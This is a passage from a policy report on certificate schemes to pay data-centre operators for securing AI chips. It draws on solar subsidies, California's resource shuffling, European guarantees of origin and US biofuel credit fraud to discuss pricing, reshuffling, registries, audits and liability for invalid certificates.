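The 2006 price was close to right, so most of the later overpayment came from changing it too slowly. By early 2012 nearly three quarters of the price for a 250-kilowatt plant was unnecessary. This estimate depends on assuming an 8% return. An earlier Flemish study assumed 15%, which would make the overpayment smaller, but Oxera argues that a 20-year guarantee leaves investors with little risk to be paid for. Several of the returns in the table are also well above 15%.

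The guaranteed price fell in steps with a plant's start date, which gave owners a reason to falsify it. The Brussels Times' *€170 million in green certificate fraud discovered* (2026) reports that between 2018 and 2025 the grid operator's checks stopped €172 million in payments, mostly because owners had falsified the dates on invoices and inspection reports. The operator had already paid out more than €62 million and has recovered about €26 million of that. If a compute scheme lowers its guaranteed price over time, a signed measurement from the chip would be safer evidence of the start date than an invoice.

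A price floor is still useful if it covers only newly secured chips. Suppose the quota is 150,000 certificates and a public agency promises to buy any surplus at $300 each. If every compliant chip qualifies, buyers and the agency together pay $78 million, $60 million of it for chips that already complied. If only newly secured chips qualify for the scheme and the floor, and the regulator cuts the quota to 50,000 so that they can fill it, buyers and the agency pay only $18 million. In both cases, 60,000 more chips become secure.

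A price ceiling protects buyers when the quota proves too high, usually by letting them pay a fee instead of handing in a certificate. But in a shortage the ceiling becomes the price. With a quota of 300,000, everybody eligible and a $500 ceiling, the 40,000 chips that are expensive to secure stay insecure. Buyers pay $150 million in certificates and fees, or $2,500 for each of the 60,000 newly secured chips. A quota of 260,000 would have secured the same chips for $78 million. If the regulator returns the fees to certificate holders, as Britain did, owners earn about $577 for each chip that complies.

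The right ceiling is hard to pick in advance. In Oxera's model of Britain in 2010, a buy-out price of 3 pence delivered 95% of the quota under its central assumptions, 72% if electricity was cheap and plants expensive, and 100% if electricity was expensive and plants cheap. Offshore wind needed a ceiling of 3 pence, twice the 1.5 pence that onshore wind needed.

### Auctions

An auction could reveal costs that a regulator doesn't know. Owners would state the lowest payment they would accept to secure their chips, and an agency would accept the lowest bids. If it paid each winner its own bid and everybody bid honestly, securing the 100,000 chips in the example would cost $53.04 million. But owners who can secure their chips for $300 each have no reason to bid that little if they expect the highest winning bid to be $876. If they bid $800, the total is $83.04 million, only $4.56 million less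 than paying every winner $876 per chip.

Auctions also need an eligibility rule. Owners of chips that already comply can bid one dollar and make a profit, so an auction open to everybody selects the owners who need the money least. Small rounds held every few months would probably suit compute better than a large annual one, because bids would reflect current costs and a mistake would affect fewer certificates. With so few large owners, the agency would also need a maximum price and a limit on how much one company could win.

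### Issuing fewer certificates than chips

When it's unclear which chips are additional, a scheme might issue less than one certificate per chip. If a third of the 300,000 chips are additional, each chip gets a third of a certificate, and the 100,000 certificates match the number of newly secured chips. This makes buyers' claims more accurate, which matters if they buy certificates instead of securing their own data centres.

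The owners of the expensive chips still need $876 each, so a whole certificate has to cost $2,628, and 100,000 certificates cost $262.8 million, the same as before.

If the certificate price stays at $876, each chip earns $292, which is less than the $300 needed for even the chips that are cheapest to secure. No owner secures any more chips, but the owners of the 200,000 chips that already complied still collect $58.4 million. Discounting cuts everyone's payment equally, so the owners who drop out are those who needed the payment to cover the cost of securing their chips.

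The discount also depends on the share of chips that are additional, a number the registry doesn't have. A discount, like the 10% deduction in the UN's carbon rules, is a reasonable margin for error after stricter tests, but a poor substitute for them.

### How many years to pay

The Flemish solar scheme paid for far longer than it needed to. Van Humbeeck and colleagues observed that panels earned back their cost within a few years, but the guaranteed payments lasted for 20. AI chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner than solar panels, so a compute scheme would need a shorter payment period.

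Nearly all of today's AI computing capacity is new, so there is little evidence of how long modern chips stay in service. An owner has reason to keep a chip running as long as its rent covers the cost of running it. Sarı's median rent for chips of the H100's class is still $1.60 an hour, although the H100 came out in 2022. If power and cooling cost $0.10 an hour and the rent halved every year, it would fall to that cost in four years. If the rent fell by 30% a year, that would take nearly eight years. The owner might replace the chip earlier, though, to use the building's power for faster chips.

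Since these estimates vary so much, the cost of the upgrade is a better basis for the payment period than the life of the chip. The retrofit described earlier took $1,264 upfront, and its operator required a 20% return. If certificates are the only income, the operator needs:

| Payment period | Needed per year | Total at that rate | Total at $876 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,517 | $1,517 | $876 (too little) |
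| 2 years | $827 | $1,655 | $1,752 |
| 3 years | $600 | $1,800 | $2,628 |
| 5 years | $423 | $2,113 | $4,380 |

At $876 a year, two years of payments are enough and a third would overpay the operator. But two years leave almost no margin if the price falls, and an operator that expects to replace its chips soon may not want to rely on the price at all. Three years at a lower price, around $600, would be a sensible default for chip upgrades. Walls and locks last longer than the chips they protect, so an operator that moves new chips into the same secured hall shouldn't get a new payment period for the building work.

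A short payment period saves less than the table suggests while the industry is growing this fast. Like a three-year age limit, a three-year payment period would exclude only about 6% of capacity at 2.5-fold annual growth, but about 30% at 1.5-fold growth. The limit mainly protects against the cost of promises made now that are still running when growth slows.

Security may also lapse when payments end, because guards and monitoring cost money every year and an operator whose customers won't pay for them may drop them. The scheme could offer a renewal that covers only running costs, after checking whether this security has since become legally required or common practice. If it refuses to renew, some of the chips it paid to secure will probably lose that protection.

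### Changing the terms for chips already approved

Regulators that discover an overpayment can lower the rate for new plants, but cutting payments to existing ones is much harder. In July 2022 the Flemish government proposed that the 20-year support for solar plants built before 2013 should end on 31 December 2023. The Flemish Government's *Ontwerp van decreet tot wijziging van het Energiedecreet van 8 mei 2009* would have let an owner apply for a five-year extension, renewable once, if the plant could not stay profitable without it. Owners receiving less than €200,000 over three tax years would have kept their support, since the European subsidy rules behind the change don't apply to such small sums.

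ODE Vlaanderen, the renewable-energy industry body, objected to the cut. Its *onduidelijkheid troef in GSC-knip* (2023) warned of bankruptcies and uncertainty for investors. ODE Vlaanderen also launched an online tool for companies to check whether the cut would affect them.

A smaller correction has run into similar trouble. Large Flemish solar parks keep earning certificates until electricity prices have been negative for six hours in a row, even though their power is surplus during those hours. The Brussels Times' *Hans Bonte declines to set timeline for cutting solar-park subsidies* reported in March 2026 that a plan to reduce this to one hour had been delayed because the country's highest administrative court had advised the government to consult Europe first and update its study of how much support the parks need. An opposition politician warned of damage claims. The Brussels Times'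 *Flanders saves nearly €200 million on energy bills* reported that by September the plan was to stop awarding certificates after 15 minutes and cut bills by €179 million.

The Flemish rules for plants built since 2013 avoid some of this because they have always allowed existing solar and wind plants' rates to be updated. A compute scheme could do the same by publishing how the rate will change with rents and retrofit costs, and how far it can fall within a payment period. Operators would want a slightly higher price for that risk, but the regulator could correct a bad rate within a year or so instead of paying it until the last approved chip finished its term.

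## Preventing relabelling, reshuffling and double payment

A scheme with an accurate registry, a sensible quota and a fair price can still fail to increase the number of compliant chips. Operators can assign their secure chips to the customers the scheme covers, move chips so that they look new, sell insecure chips to buyers outside the scheme, or collect both a grant and certificates for the same upgrade. In each case, the certificates are for real chips that meet the standard.

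### Swapping customers between regions

Reshuffling means reassigning existing compliant capacity to paying buyers while the total stays the same. Suppose customers in a region with a certificate scheme rent 500,000 H100-equivalents, and customers in a region without one rent another 500,000 from the same cloud companies. A new law requires secure chips to supply 80% of the compute used in the covered region.

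| Customers | Chips rented | Secure chips before the law | Secure chips after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered region | 500,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |
| Uncovered region | 500,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

The cloud companies comply by moving covered customers' jobs onto 200,000 secure chips that used to serve the other region, and moving that region's jobs onto the insecure chips this frees. If the scheme pays $876 a year for each secure chip that serves a covered customer, it spends $350.4 million a year without adding any secure chips. In a quota market, the certificates would be worth almost nothing, so buyers would lose less money, but the number of secure chips still wouldn't increase.

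The law has an effect only when it requires more secure chips than the companies can reassign. If long-term contracts tied up 200,000 of the other region's secure chips, only 100,000 could be reassigned, and operators would have to secure 100,000 more.

Reshuffling can still do some good if the covered customers include the AI developers whose model weights thieves most want. Those developers move onto secure chips, although customers elsewhere lose protection. A sponsor who wants this result should count protected models rather than certificates, because reshuffling can generate certificates without adding to the world's supply of secure chips.

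California has had the same problem with imported electricity, because its carbon market charges importers for emissions from power generated in other states. An importer can drop a contract with a coal plant and sign one with a hydro plant, while the coal plant sells to a neighbouring state. The California Air Resources Board, which runs the market, calls this resource shuffling and defines it as a plan to substitute cleaner power for dirtier power to reduce what the importer owes.

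California found it hard to write a rule against reshuffling. Bailey, Borenstein and colleagues (2012), in *Resource Shuffling in California's Greenhouse Gas Emissions Cap-and-Trade Market*, advised the state's regulator that its rules banned shuffling without defining it precisely. Cullenward (2014), in *Leakage in California's Carbon Market*, reports that the regulator later exempted a broad range of activities from the ban. Bushnell, Chen and Zaragoza-Watkins simulated the western US electricity market using data from 2007 and found that the rules would allow enough reshuffling to limit the effect of the cap. In the economy-wide model of Caron, Rausch and Winchester, described in *Leakage from Sub-national Climate Initiatives*, emissions in other states rise by 45% of California's own cut if there are no rules on imports, and by 9% if the cap covers imports and the state can enforce a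 ban on shuffling.

The regulator says that shuffling has not happened, and points out that two thirds of the coal capacity once contracted to California has retired. This is reasonable evidence, since a closed plant can't sell to anyone else. But coal plants have also closed in states with no carbon price, so the closures don't show what California's rules achieved. The simulations only predict what companies would gain from doing, so they don't show what companies did.

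California's definition also depends on motive, which is hard to prove. Under a similar rule for compute, a cloud company could say that it moved a customer for speed or price, so a compute scheme would do better to count chips.

### The three conditions for clean power

Electricity certificates have the same weakness as the law in the example. Many environmental groups and technology companies want to fix it by requiring, as section 45V does, that the clean power come from a new plant in the buyer's region and be generated in the same hour the buyer uses it.

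Dunkle Werner and Levinson tested the three conditions using the government forecast described earlier, which divides the US into 133 areas and the year into 8,760 hours. For each area and hour, the forecast gives the emissions that one more megawatt-hour of demand would cause. They averaged these figures, giving more weight to places and hours with more qualifying clean power.

In 2025, an extra megawatt-hour of ordinary demand caused 774 kilograms of emissions from existing plants, while demand that met all three conditions caused 775. By 2030 the figures are 574 and 530, and by 2040 the gap is 18%. The gap is small because, when a data centre claims the output of plants that developers were going to build anyway, other customers have to use something else, usually gas or coal. The low estimate of 69% given earlier also allows for the new plants that growing demand brings.

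The rule on new plants cuts the share of US electricity that could qualify in 2030 from 63% to 7.2%. Buyers that can't adjust their electricity use to the weather can use less. Those that need to run at full capacity for at least a quarter of the year's hours can use 6.4%, and those that need to do so for three quarters can use 2.3%, or 107 terawatt-hours. In another forecast, US data centres add 45 to 95 terawatt-hours of demand between 2027 and 2028 alone.

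Dunkle Werner and Levinson point out that any sufficiently tight restriction, even one that recognised only power bought on Tuesdays, would push buyers to use less electricity or pay for new plants. Their estimates apply to small increases in demand, though. They cite an earlier model of the western US in which demand for clean power was about as large as all current industrial use. In that model, hourly matching led to zero emissions in California and the Pacific Northwest because developers built more clean plants there.

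This weakens the case for region and hour rules in compute. The smaller shares above depend on buyers being inflexible, and data centres can already shift some of their work to other hours and places. The more easily buyers can move their work, the more existing capacity they can claim before anyone has to add new capacity.

### The timing wedge

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons*, look at the hourly problem from the grid's side. Their "timing wedge" is the average amount of a data centre's electricity use that clean power doesn't cover in the hour when the data centre uses it:

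W = E[max(ℓ − m, 0)]

Here ℓ is the data centre's use in a given hour, m is the clean energy delivered to it in that hour, and E means the average over all hours.

Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours every hour and contracts with a solar farm that produces 200 in half the hours and nothing in the rest. The annual totals match, so the company can claim to be 100% renewable. But the grid supplies everything in half the hours, so W is 50. The surplus from the sunny hours also averages 50 over the year, and it can't undo the burning of gas at night.

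In the model, a company that only buys certificates has the largest possible wedge (100 here), because the certificates deliver nothing to the company. A contract with a new plant leaves part of the wedge, and on-site generation with enough storage closes nearly all of it. The model also ranks these choices by how many new plants they lead to. Investors demand a higher return when a plant's income is less certain, and on-site deals offer the most certain income. Certificates alone lead to almost no new plants, largely because the model assumes that most of the certificate money goes to existing plants. Golden and colleagues say they haven't tested the ranking.

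They tested whether AI activity strains local grids by comparing areas near the data centres of companies that released large AI models with areas without them, before and after each release. The data cover power quality at 72 utilities, hourly output from fossil-fuel generators, and wholesale prices in PJM, the largest US grid operator. After a release, the average customer near an AI data centre had roughly 1.5 to 2 outages a year instead of one. Fossil-fuel generators within 20 miles each produced about 5 to 6 megawatt-hours more per hour. Wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the worst-affected zone.

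The price figure is doubtful. Golden and colleagues' formula sets the price increase equal to the increase in demand divided by the elasticity of supply (how strongly supply responds to price). The worst-affected zone has an elasticity of 31.64, so a 25% price rise would need demand to grow by about 800%. The generator result also has a weakness, because the method assumes that both groups of areas were following the same path before each release, but output near the data centres was already higher two months earlier. Golden and colleagues attribute this to training, which is plausible, but they rarely know where or when a model was trained.

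The most interesting result is that power quality improved near data centres with their own generators. Only 87 facilities had them, and those sites may differ in other ways. None of the estimates compares companies that bought certificates with companies that didn't, so the data give much stronger support to the claim that AI strains grids than to the claim that certificates fail to help.

### Europe's guarantees of origin

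Europe's electricity certificates, called guarantees of origin, have almost no matching rules, and the result has been oversupply and low prices. The European Commission study estimates the oversupply at about 100 terawatt-hours a year. Since 2015 the number of certificates issued has grown by an average of 74 terawatt-hours a year, while the number used has grown by only 59. The price was about €0.40 per megawatt-hour at the end of 2024, and after fees and other costs producers across Europe earned perhaps €140 million a year. By comparison, Germany alone invested €37.3 billion in renewables in 2023.

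Certificates are also sold far from where the power was generated. Norway, which gets most of its electricity from hydropower, is the largest exporter of certificates, and Germany is the largest importer. Yet between 2020 and 2022, 72% to 87% of the Norwegian companies that reported to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from businesses, used the average mix of their local grid, compared with 29% to 37% in Germany. These Norwegian companies therefore reported low emissions because of the same dams whose certificates German companies had bought.

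Certificates can be shifted in time too. Ireland, Italy, Lithuania and Portugal let certificates last the full eighteen months that EU rules allow, while most countries limit them to twelve. The study warns that this "vintage swapping" can lower prices in a market that already has too many certificates. France requires a certificate from the same month as the electricity it covers.

### Which matching rules suit compute

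Each computing job runs on identifiable chips, so a registry can record which supplier served which buyer. Electricity rules only approximate this link by matching hour and region.

| Electricity rule | Problem in compute | Better rule |
|---|---|---|
| New supply | Most AI chips are new anyway | Pay for increases in the whole fleet's compliant chips |
| Same hour | A secure chip can sit idle while the job runs on an insecure one | Match the job to the chips that ran it |
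| Same region | Jobs can move to another region within minutes | Check the chip's location, and only if location is part of the condition |

The hour rule would do little to protect a buyer's work, because a developer could still train a model on insecure chips while buying certificates from secure ones that sat idle in the same city at the same time. The hospital that bought certificates from one data centre and kept its records in another had the same problem. If a buyer wants its own work protected, the certificate should list the serial numbers of the chips that did the work.

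The region rule fails because queries, unlike electricity, can be sent to another region without transmission lines, over an ordinary network connection. In a simulation by Golden and colleagues, spreading the work of answering users' queries across many smaller data centres cuts the added demand in one zone from 162 megawatt-hours per hour to 4. That would help the local grid, but the same flexibility would let a cloud company satisfy a regional rule by rerouting jobs without moving any chips. Privacy laws and the need for quick responses keep some jobs in place, but probably too few to rely on.

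If the sponsors want more secure chips, eligibility shouldn't depend on whom a chip serves. In the earlier example, each cloud company owns the same number of secure chips before and after the law, so a scheme that paid only for increases in that number would pay nothing. The difficulty is then that operators can move and sell the chips.

### One record for each chip

Several proposals for controlling AI chips already include most of the record that a certificate scheme needs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests giving each advanced chip an identifier and tracking it from factory to destruction, much as inspectors track nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have manufacturers, sellers and resellers report each transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would require owners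 to register where their chips are and update the record at each sale. It rates such a registry as highly feasible within a year.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is a little more cautious about registering chips, because manufacturers make millions of them a year and owners can easily move them. But registration could start at the factory, since few factories can make advanced chips (fewer than two dozen in 2023, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

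Certificates would also need to record the date the chip first went into service, the date it first met the certified condition, the number of certificates issued for it, and any other public money spent on its compliance. None of these entries should reset when the chip moves or changes hands.

Without that rule, moving chips could be profitable. Suppose a scheme dates chips by their installation at a site and pays $876 per chip each year for three years, or $2,628 in total. Moving an H100 takes three weeks, which costs $806 in lost rent at Sarı's median price, plus $200 for shipping. An operator that swaps 10,000 chips at one secure site with 10,000 at another would spend $20 million and collect $52.6 million without adding any secure chips at either site. Two countries with separate registries would create the same opportunity even if each kept perfect records, because an operator could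 collect all three years of payments for a chip in one country and then start again in the other. To prevent this, the countries would have to share their records.

Moving chips can improve compliance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, would require owners to move chips out of buildings that can't be adequately secured or monitored, and to combine clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents in larger sites. A chip that moves from an insecure building to a secure one should therefore be able to earn certificates as a conversion, keeping its original service date and remaining subject to its owner's baseline. If the move pushes a secure chip into an insecure building, the owner's total of secure chips hasn't changed, and the move should earn nothing.

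### Selling insecure chips outside the scheme

An operator can also raise the compliant share of its fleet by getting rid of chips that don't comply. Suppose it owns 100,000 chips, 30,000 of them secure, and its baseline is 30% of its fleet. It sells 40,000 insecure chips to a company in a country without a scheme. Half of its remaining 60,000 chips are now secure. Its baseline falls to 18,000, so it earns certificates for the other 12,000 secure chips, worth $10.5 million a year. The 40,000 chips it sold are as insecure as before and may never appear in the registry again.

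If each chip's share of the baseline follows its serial number, as suggested earlier, the share passes to the buyer when a chip is sold within the scheme. A buyer outside the scheme has no baseline, so the share should stay with the seller. This keeps the baseline at 30,000 and the payment at zero. The seller could remove the share by proving that the chip had been destroyed.

The opposite rule should apply to chips that an operator acquires. If an operator buys 20,000 secure chips from a company outside the scheme, its compliant total rises by 20,000 but the worldwide total stays the same. The registry should add all 20,000 to the buyer's baseline unless the records show that the chips became secure after the purchase.

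Both rules also require each corporate group to have a single baseline, as suggested earlier, and to report every chip it holds, including those abroad, in joint ventures or in finance subsidiaries. Large cloud companies would object to revealing where all their chips are, but they could give the registry the full list in confidence and publish only totals.

However, participants' reports won't show when an operator outside the scheme buys new insecure chips to serve customers who find secure ones too expensive. A registry that tracked chips from the factory would at least show how many were going to such operators, and sponsors could compare that number with the increase they were paying for.

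### Two payments for one upgrade

Governments may also pay for chip security through grants or tax credits. The security retrofit from earlier sections costs $1,264 upfront, and an operator that wants a 20% annual return over three years needs $600 a year from it. If a grant covers half the upfront cost, or $632, the operator needs only $300 a year but still receives $876 from certificates.

Banning grant recipients from the certificate scheme would go too far. If certificates paid only $300, the operator would need both payments to do the retrofit. Deducting the grant from the certificate payments is fairer, as long as the scheme allows for the grant arriving first. Spreading the $632 grant evenly over three years would deduct $211 a year, but the grant is worth $300 a year to an operator with a 20% return, who would end up $89 a year ahead.

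The European Commission study compares how European countries treat certificates for subsidised electricity. Germany, Ireland, Lithuania and Serbia don't issue them. France, Italy and six other countries auction them. Austria and Spain allow them to be traded only domestically, and Bulgaria cancels them immediately. Several countries, including Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, issue them as usual.

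Germany's refusal to issue certificates for subsidised renewable power prevents double payment, but it also pushes German buyers towards imported certificates. These imports have been rising by about 15 terawatt-hours a year. A similar ban in compute would stop a hospital from getting a certificate for a secure cluster partly funded by a grant.

A compute scheme could avoid this by auctioning part of each chip's certificates. At a price of $876, the grant in the example is worth 34% of a chip's certificates. The registry would issue all of them, auction that 34% and return the money to the agency that paid the grant. The operator would receive $576 a year in certificates and the equivalent of $300 from the grant, the same $876 as a neighbour without one. If the operator received the grant after joining the scheme, the registry could start withholding certificates from the next issue.

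## Issuing, auditing and correcting certificates

To limit costs, a scheme should apply its quickest tests first. An official can check a date or a serial number in minutes, while an investment analysis can take weeks and depends on figures that the applicant supplies.

### From application to correction

1. **Application.** The operator lists its chips by serial number before it commits to the upgrade. An operator that finishes the work without knowing whether it will receive certificates has probably shown that it didn't need them.
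2. **Evidence check.** The registry confirms who holds the chips, when each entered service and whether it already meets the certified condition.
3. **Eligibility decision.** Officials look at the dates, then at legal and contractual duties, and only then at the finances.
4. **Baseline.** For chips already in service, the registry subtracts the number it expects to comply without payment.
5. **Issuance.** The registry issues certificates each month for chip-hours already completed, never for future ones.
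6. **Audit.** Auditors visit sites at random and re-examine some of the approvals.
7. **Correction.** The registry cancels or replaces invalid certificates, and the regulator changes rules that admit too many windfalls.

Under a US export rule of November 2026, exporters are expected to keep records of how foreign data centres check who owns their customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A registry could ask for these records as evidence if its eligibility condition covers ownership.

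### Five applicants

Five operators apply to a scheme that pays $876 per chip-year.

| Applicant's chips | Number | Annual cost if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant and already running | 50,000 | $43.80 million | Refuse |
| Compliant, ordered before the announcement | 80,000 | $70.08 million | Refuse |
| Retrofits that pay only with the certificate | 40,000 | $35.04 million | Pay |
| Moved from another secure site | 30,000 | $26.28 million | Refuse |
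| New, and compliant because of the payment | 20,000 | $17.52 million | Pay |
| Total | 220,000 | $192.72 million | Pay $52.56 million |

Paying everybody would cost $3,212 per additional chip-year, compared with $876 for paying only the two groups whose chip-years are additional. Officials can refuse 160,000 of the chips using dates and serial numbers alone, so they need to study the finances of only two applicants.

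| Refused chips | Rule | Evidence | Likely appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already running | Vintage date | First signed measurement; older promises to insurers and customers | "We will drop our controls if only our rivals are paid" |
| Ordered early | Order date | The chip maker's order book, not just the applicant's copy | "We ordered the chips early but chose the secure building later" |
| Moved | Service date stays with the serial number | Signed measurements and audits from the old site | "The old site wasn't secure" |

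The operator with running chips should usually lose its appeal, because its customers' contracts probably require the controls. If those contracts are ending, the small separate quota for older chips is a better remedy than full payment.

The other two appeals could be right. If building plans show that the early buyer chose the secure site after the announcement, officials should assess that choice as an upgrade with its own finances. If audits show that the moved chips came from an insecure site, the move is a conversion and the chips count against their owner's baseline.

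The approvals need evidence too. In the earlier example, the retrofit costs $600 per chip-year and earns a premium of $400. If an examiner cuts the cost by 10% and raises the premium by 10%, the retrofit still loses $100 per chip-year without certificates. None of the 40,000 chips complied before the announcement or on application, so the baseline is zero.

The new chips are harder to judge. Their operator can show an order placed after the announcement and quotations for both an ordinary building and a secure one. But an operator that always intended to choose the secure building could obtain the same quotations, and the examiner might not be able to tell the difference.

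A mistake about a date could still cost more than a mistake about these 20,000 chips. If the early buyer cancelled its contract, signed a new one and fooled the examiner, the annual bill would rise from $52.56 million to $122.64 million, or $2,044 per additional chip-year.

### One chip, one registry

US electricity markets have dealt with duplicate certificates since 2001, when Texas launched the first tracking system. Eastern Research Group's *Status and Trends Report on U.S. Energy Attribute Tracking Systems*, written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), counts nine main systems and concludes that they have avoided double counting. A certificate system for AI compute could adopt most of their rules.

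| Electricity rule | Counterpart in compute |
|---|---|
| A generator registers in only one system at a time, and the systems publish lists so that others can check | Each serial number belongs to one registry, and registries share their lists |
| The owner reports 100% of a registered unit's output | The operator reports every hour of every registered chip |
| When a certificate moves to another system, the old system retires it and the new one re-creates it | Two countries do the same when they trade certificates |
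| Software in most systems compares reported output with the most a plant could produce | 10,000 H100s can't earn more than 87.6 million certificates a year at one per chip-hour |

The reporting rule matters because an operator that reports only its good hours can hide the bad ones. Baker and colleagues describe a similar check for AI workloads. Chips would produce signed records of what they ran and how many GPU-hours it took. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has could then compare the recorded hours with the site's total GPU-hours, and missing hours would point to undeclared work.

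Full monitoring would be expensive for small clusters, and electricity certificate systems make allowances for small plants. The system for the western US lets generators of up to 360 kilowatts report their own meter readings, subject to the same quality and auditing standards as other data. New York lets an owner register several small units together, up to one megawatt in total.

The electricity tracking systems record wholesale trades, so they can't show what a retailer told its customers. Eastern Research Group warns that these systems do not replace outside certification, because audits often don't extend to the final consumer.

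A compute registry would also need a list of existing chips from before the announcement to reliably identify which chips were running and which had been moved. According to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a census would probably draw on chip makers' records and any government registries. The paper suggests registering even fairly modest data-centre chips, since each extra entry costs little. It also warns that governments could press companies to falsify records.

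*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) treats adding a cheap physical identifier to each chip as an unsolved problem. The secret keys that manufacturers already put in chips may be enough to identify many of those chips. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*, a Vietnamese report based on The Register, Nvidia's monitoring service uses these keys to sign readings of power use, temperature and network delay. These readings could show that a chip was running in a given hour, but they go to Nvidia's servers, so an independent registry would need access to them.

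### Sampling chips and approvals

Auditors can inspect a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 5% of the chips at a site fail the standard, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% fail, the sample has to be about 300 for the same chance. The required sample is nearly the same for a site with 10,000 chips as for one with 40,000, so auditing the larger site takes little extra work.

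*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also proposes random audits of a chip register and would make the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, which would give companies a reason to report sales promptly. In a certificate scheme, the same rule would determine who has to return certificates for a chip that had left the site.

Auditors should probably combine timed signals with visits to check where chips are. In Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, a co-author of CSET's report says that the team simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and that physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. The team still recommends inspections to follow up suspicious results. Checking a security standard requires more visits than checking a location condition, because timed signals give no information about guards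 or locks.

Auditors should sample approvals as well as chips. For the early buyer, that would mean asking the chip maker for records of every order since before the announcement, including cancelled ones. Inspecting the chips would not reveal this problem, because all 80,000 meet the standard.

### Who pays for an invalid certificate

The US biofuel market has had large numbers of false certificates. Refiners and fuel importers must hand in certificates for a set amount of renewable fuel each year. Producers create the certificates when they make the fuel, and refiners can buy them without buying the fuel.

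EPA's *Civil Enforcement of the Renewable Fuel Standard Program* describes several companies that sold credits but made no fuel. A jury found that the owner of Clean Green Fuels had sold over 32 million credits this way, and a court sentenced him to more than 12 years in prison. The owner of Absolute Fuels pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than 15 years in prison. EPA put that company's invalid credits at over 48 million. It alleged that a third company, Green Diesel, had created more than 60 million invalid credits.

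Buyers were also liable. The EPA does not certify credits, and its position was that "the buyer must beware". In November 2011 it sent violation notices to 24 companies that had used Clean Green's credits. NATSO, the truck-stop trade association, reported fines ranging from under $500 to $350,000 on 30 buyers of credits from Clean Green and Absolute.

Buyers also had to replace the credits. Clean Green's owner sold his credits for about $9 million (roughly 28 cents per credit), but the court ordered him to pay more than 20 companies about $42 million (roughly $1.30 per credit). The difference is probably because traders resold the credits and the price had risen by the time buyers needed replacements. A refund of the original price would have covered only about a fifth of the loss, so a seller of invalid certificates should owe replacements rather than money.

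A solvent seller can replace invalid credits. Washakie Renewable Energy had to buy and retire 7.2 million credits to replace the invalid ones it had generated, and EPA then settled with the buyers for penalties alone. Sellers that had disappeared or spent the money were a bigger problem. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Settles With Users of Fraudulent Fuel Credits* reports that buyers sued sellers for breach of contract, and that a trader sued EPA for not stopping the fraud sooner.

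Buyer liability also hurt honest producers. Refiners began inspecting producers themselves and bought mainly from those they trusted, so some of the smallest producers struggled to sell. To revive the market, EPA's *RFS Renewable Identification Number (RIN) Quality Assurance Program* (2014) introduced voluntary audits by approved outside auditors. EPA had proposed two versions of the program.

| | Option A | Option B |
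|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Continuous | Quarterly |
| Who replaces an invalid credit if the producer doesn't | The auditor, up to 2% of the credits it had verified over five years | The buyer, for amounts above 2% of its yearly obligation |

Auditors found Option A's replacement fund expensive, and the fund covered less than a fifth of the nearly 480 million credits in the trial period. EPA dropped it for later credits and adopted a version of Option B. A producer now has 30 days to replace an invalid credit or defend it. If the producer fails to replace it, the buyer must. The buyer can avoid a civil penalty if an approved auditor verified the credit and the buyer did not know of the fault, cause it or own a stake in the producer. The buyer must also report the problem within five business days.

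Even the stricter Option A audits failed in one case, passing most of the suspect credits from two companies, Gen-X Energy and Southern Resources and Commodities. EPA found that the auditor, Genscape, had not followed its own approved plan. Genscape agreed in 2022 to buy and retire 24 million credits over four years, and it has left the business. Auditors check only about 8% of all biofuel credits under the programme.

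For compute, the seller should be liable first because it knows the most about its chips and its finances. The registry could hold back 10% of each seller's certificates until an audit. At one certificate per chip-hour, the reserve for the 40,000 retrofits would be about 35 million certificates a year, worth $3.5 million. If the audit found that 2,000 of the chips had been out of compliance all year, the registry would cancel about 17.5 million certificates from the reserve, and buyers would lose nothing.

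If the reserve ran out and the seller couldn't pay, buyers who had bought audited certificates in good faith should replace the rest without a penalty. Stricter liability would push buyers towards the five companies that own most AI compute. Buyers would still have some reason to choose sellers carefully, at least on matters they can check, such as whether a data centre is secure, but they can't tell whether a stranger's retrofit would have gone ahead without payment.

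Certificates for windfall chips need different treatment from certificates for chips that fail the standard. The registry should demand replacements if the early buyer hid its first contract. But if the application form never asked about earlier orders, the regulator made the mistake, and cancelling the certificates would punish a seller and buyers who followed the rules.

### Signs of windfall issuance

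A regulator can look for windfalls without knowing any individual operator's motives.

| Sign | Data needed | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate prices near zero | Sale prices | Upgrades have become cheap |
| Most certificates go to early entrants | Dates of application and first compliance | Some operators moved quickly because of the scheme |
| Paid and unpaid operators comply at the same rate | Compliance of operators outside the scheme | Unpaid operators upgraded to keep up with paid rivals |
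| Applicants' reported losses are only just large enough to pass | Investment figures | Many projects really are borderline |
| Operators keep every control after payments end | Checks after the last payment | Most of the cost was upfront |

US systems for tracking electricity certificates record when each plant opened but generally not what certificates sold for, though one system records prices for solar certificates. A compute registry should require sellers to report prices.

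The signs are more informative together. If the price is near zero and most certificates go to chips that complied before their owners applied, the quota is probably too low or the date rule too weak. If the price is near zero but many previously insecure chips are joining, the scheme may have made security cheaper.

### Admitting operators in stages

Comparing paid with unpaid operators can mislead because operators choose whether to apply, as the sulphur programme showed. A regulator can avoid this by admitting eligible applicants in random order.

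Take 200 cloud companies of similar size that have passed the date checks. The regulator admits 100 of them at random in January and the rest a year later. By December, 70 companies in the first group meet the standard and 45 in the second. The payment therefore caused about 25 of the 70 to comply. In general, if a share p₁ of admitted companies comply and a share p₀ of waiting ones do, then
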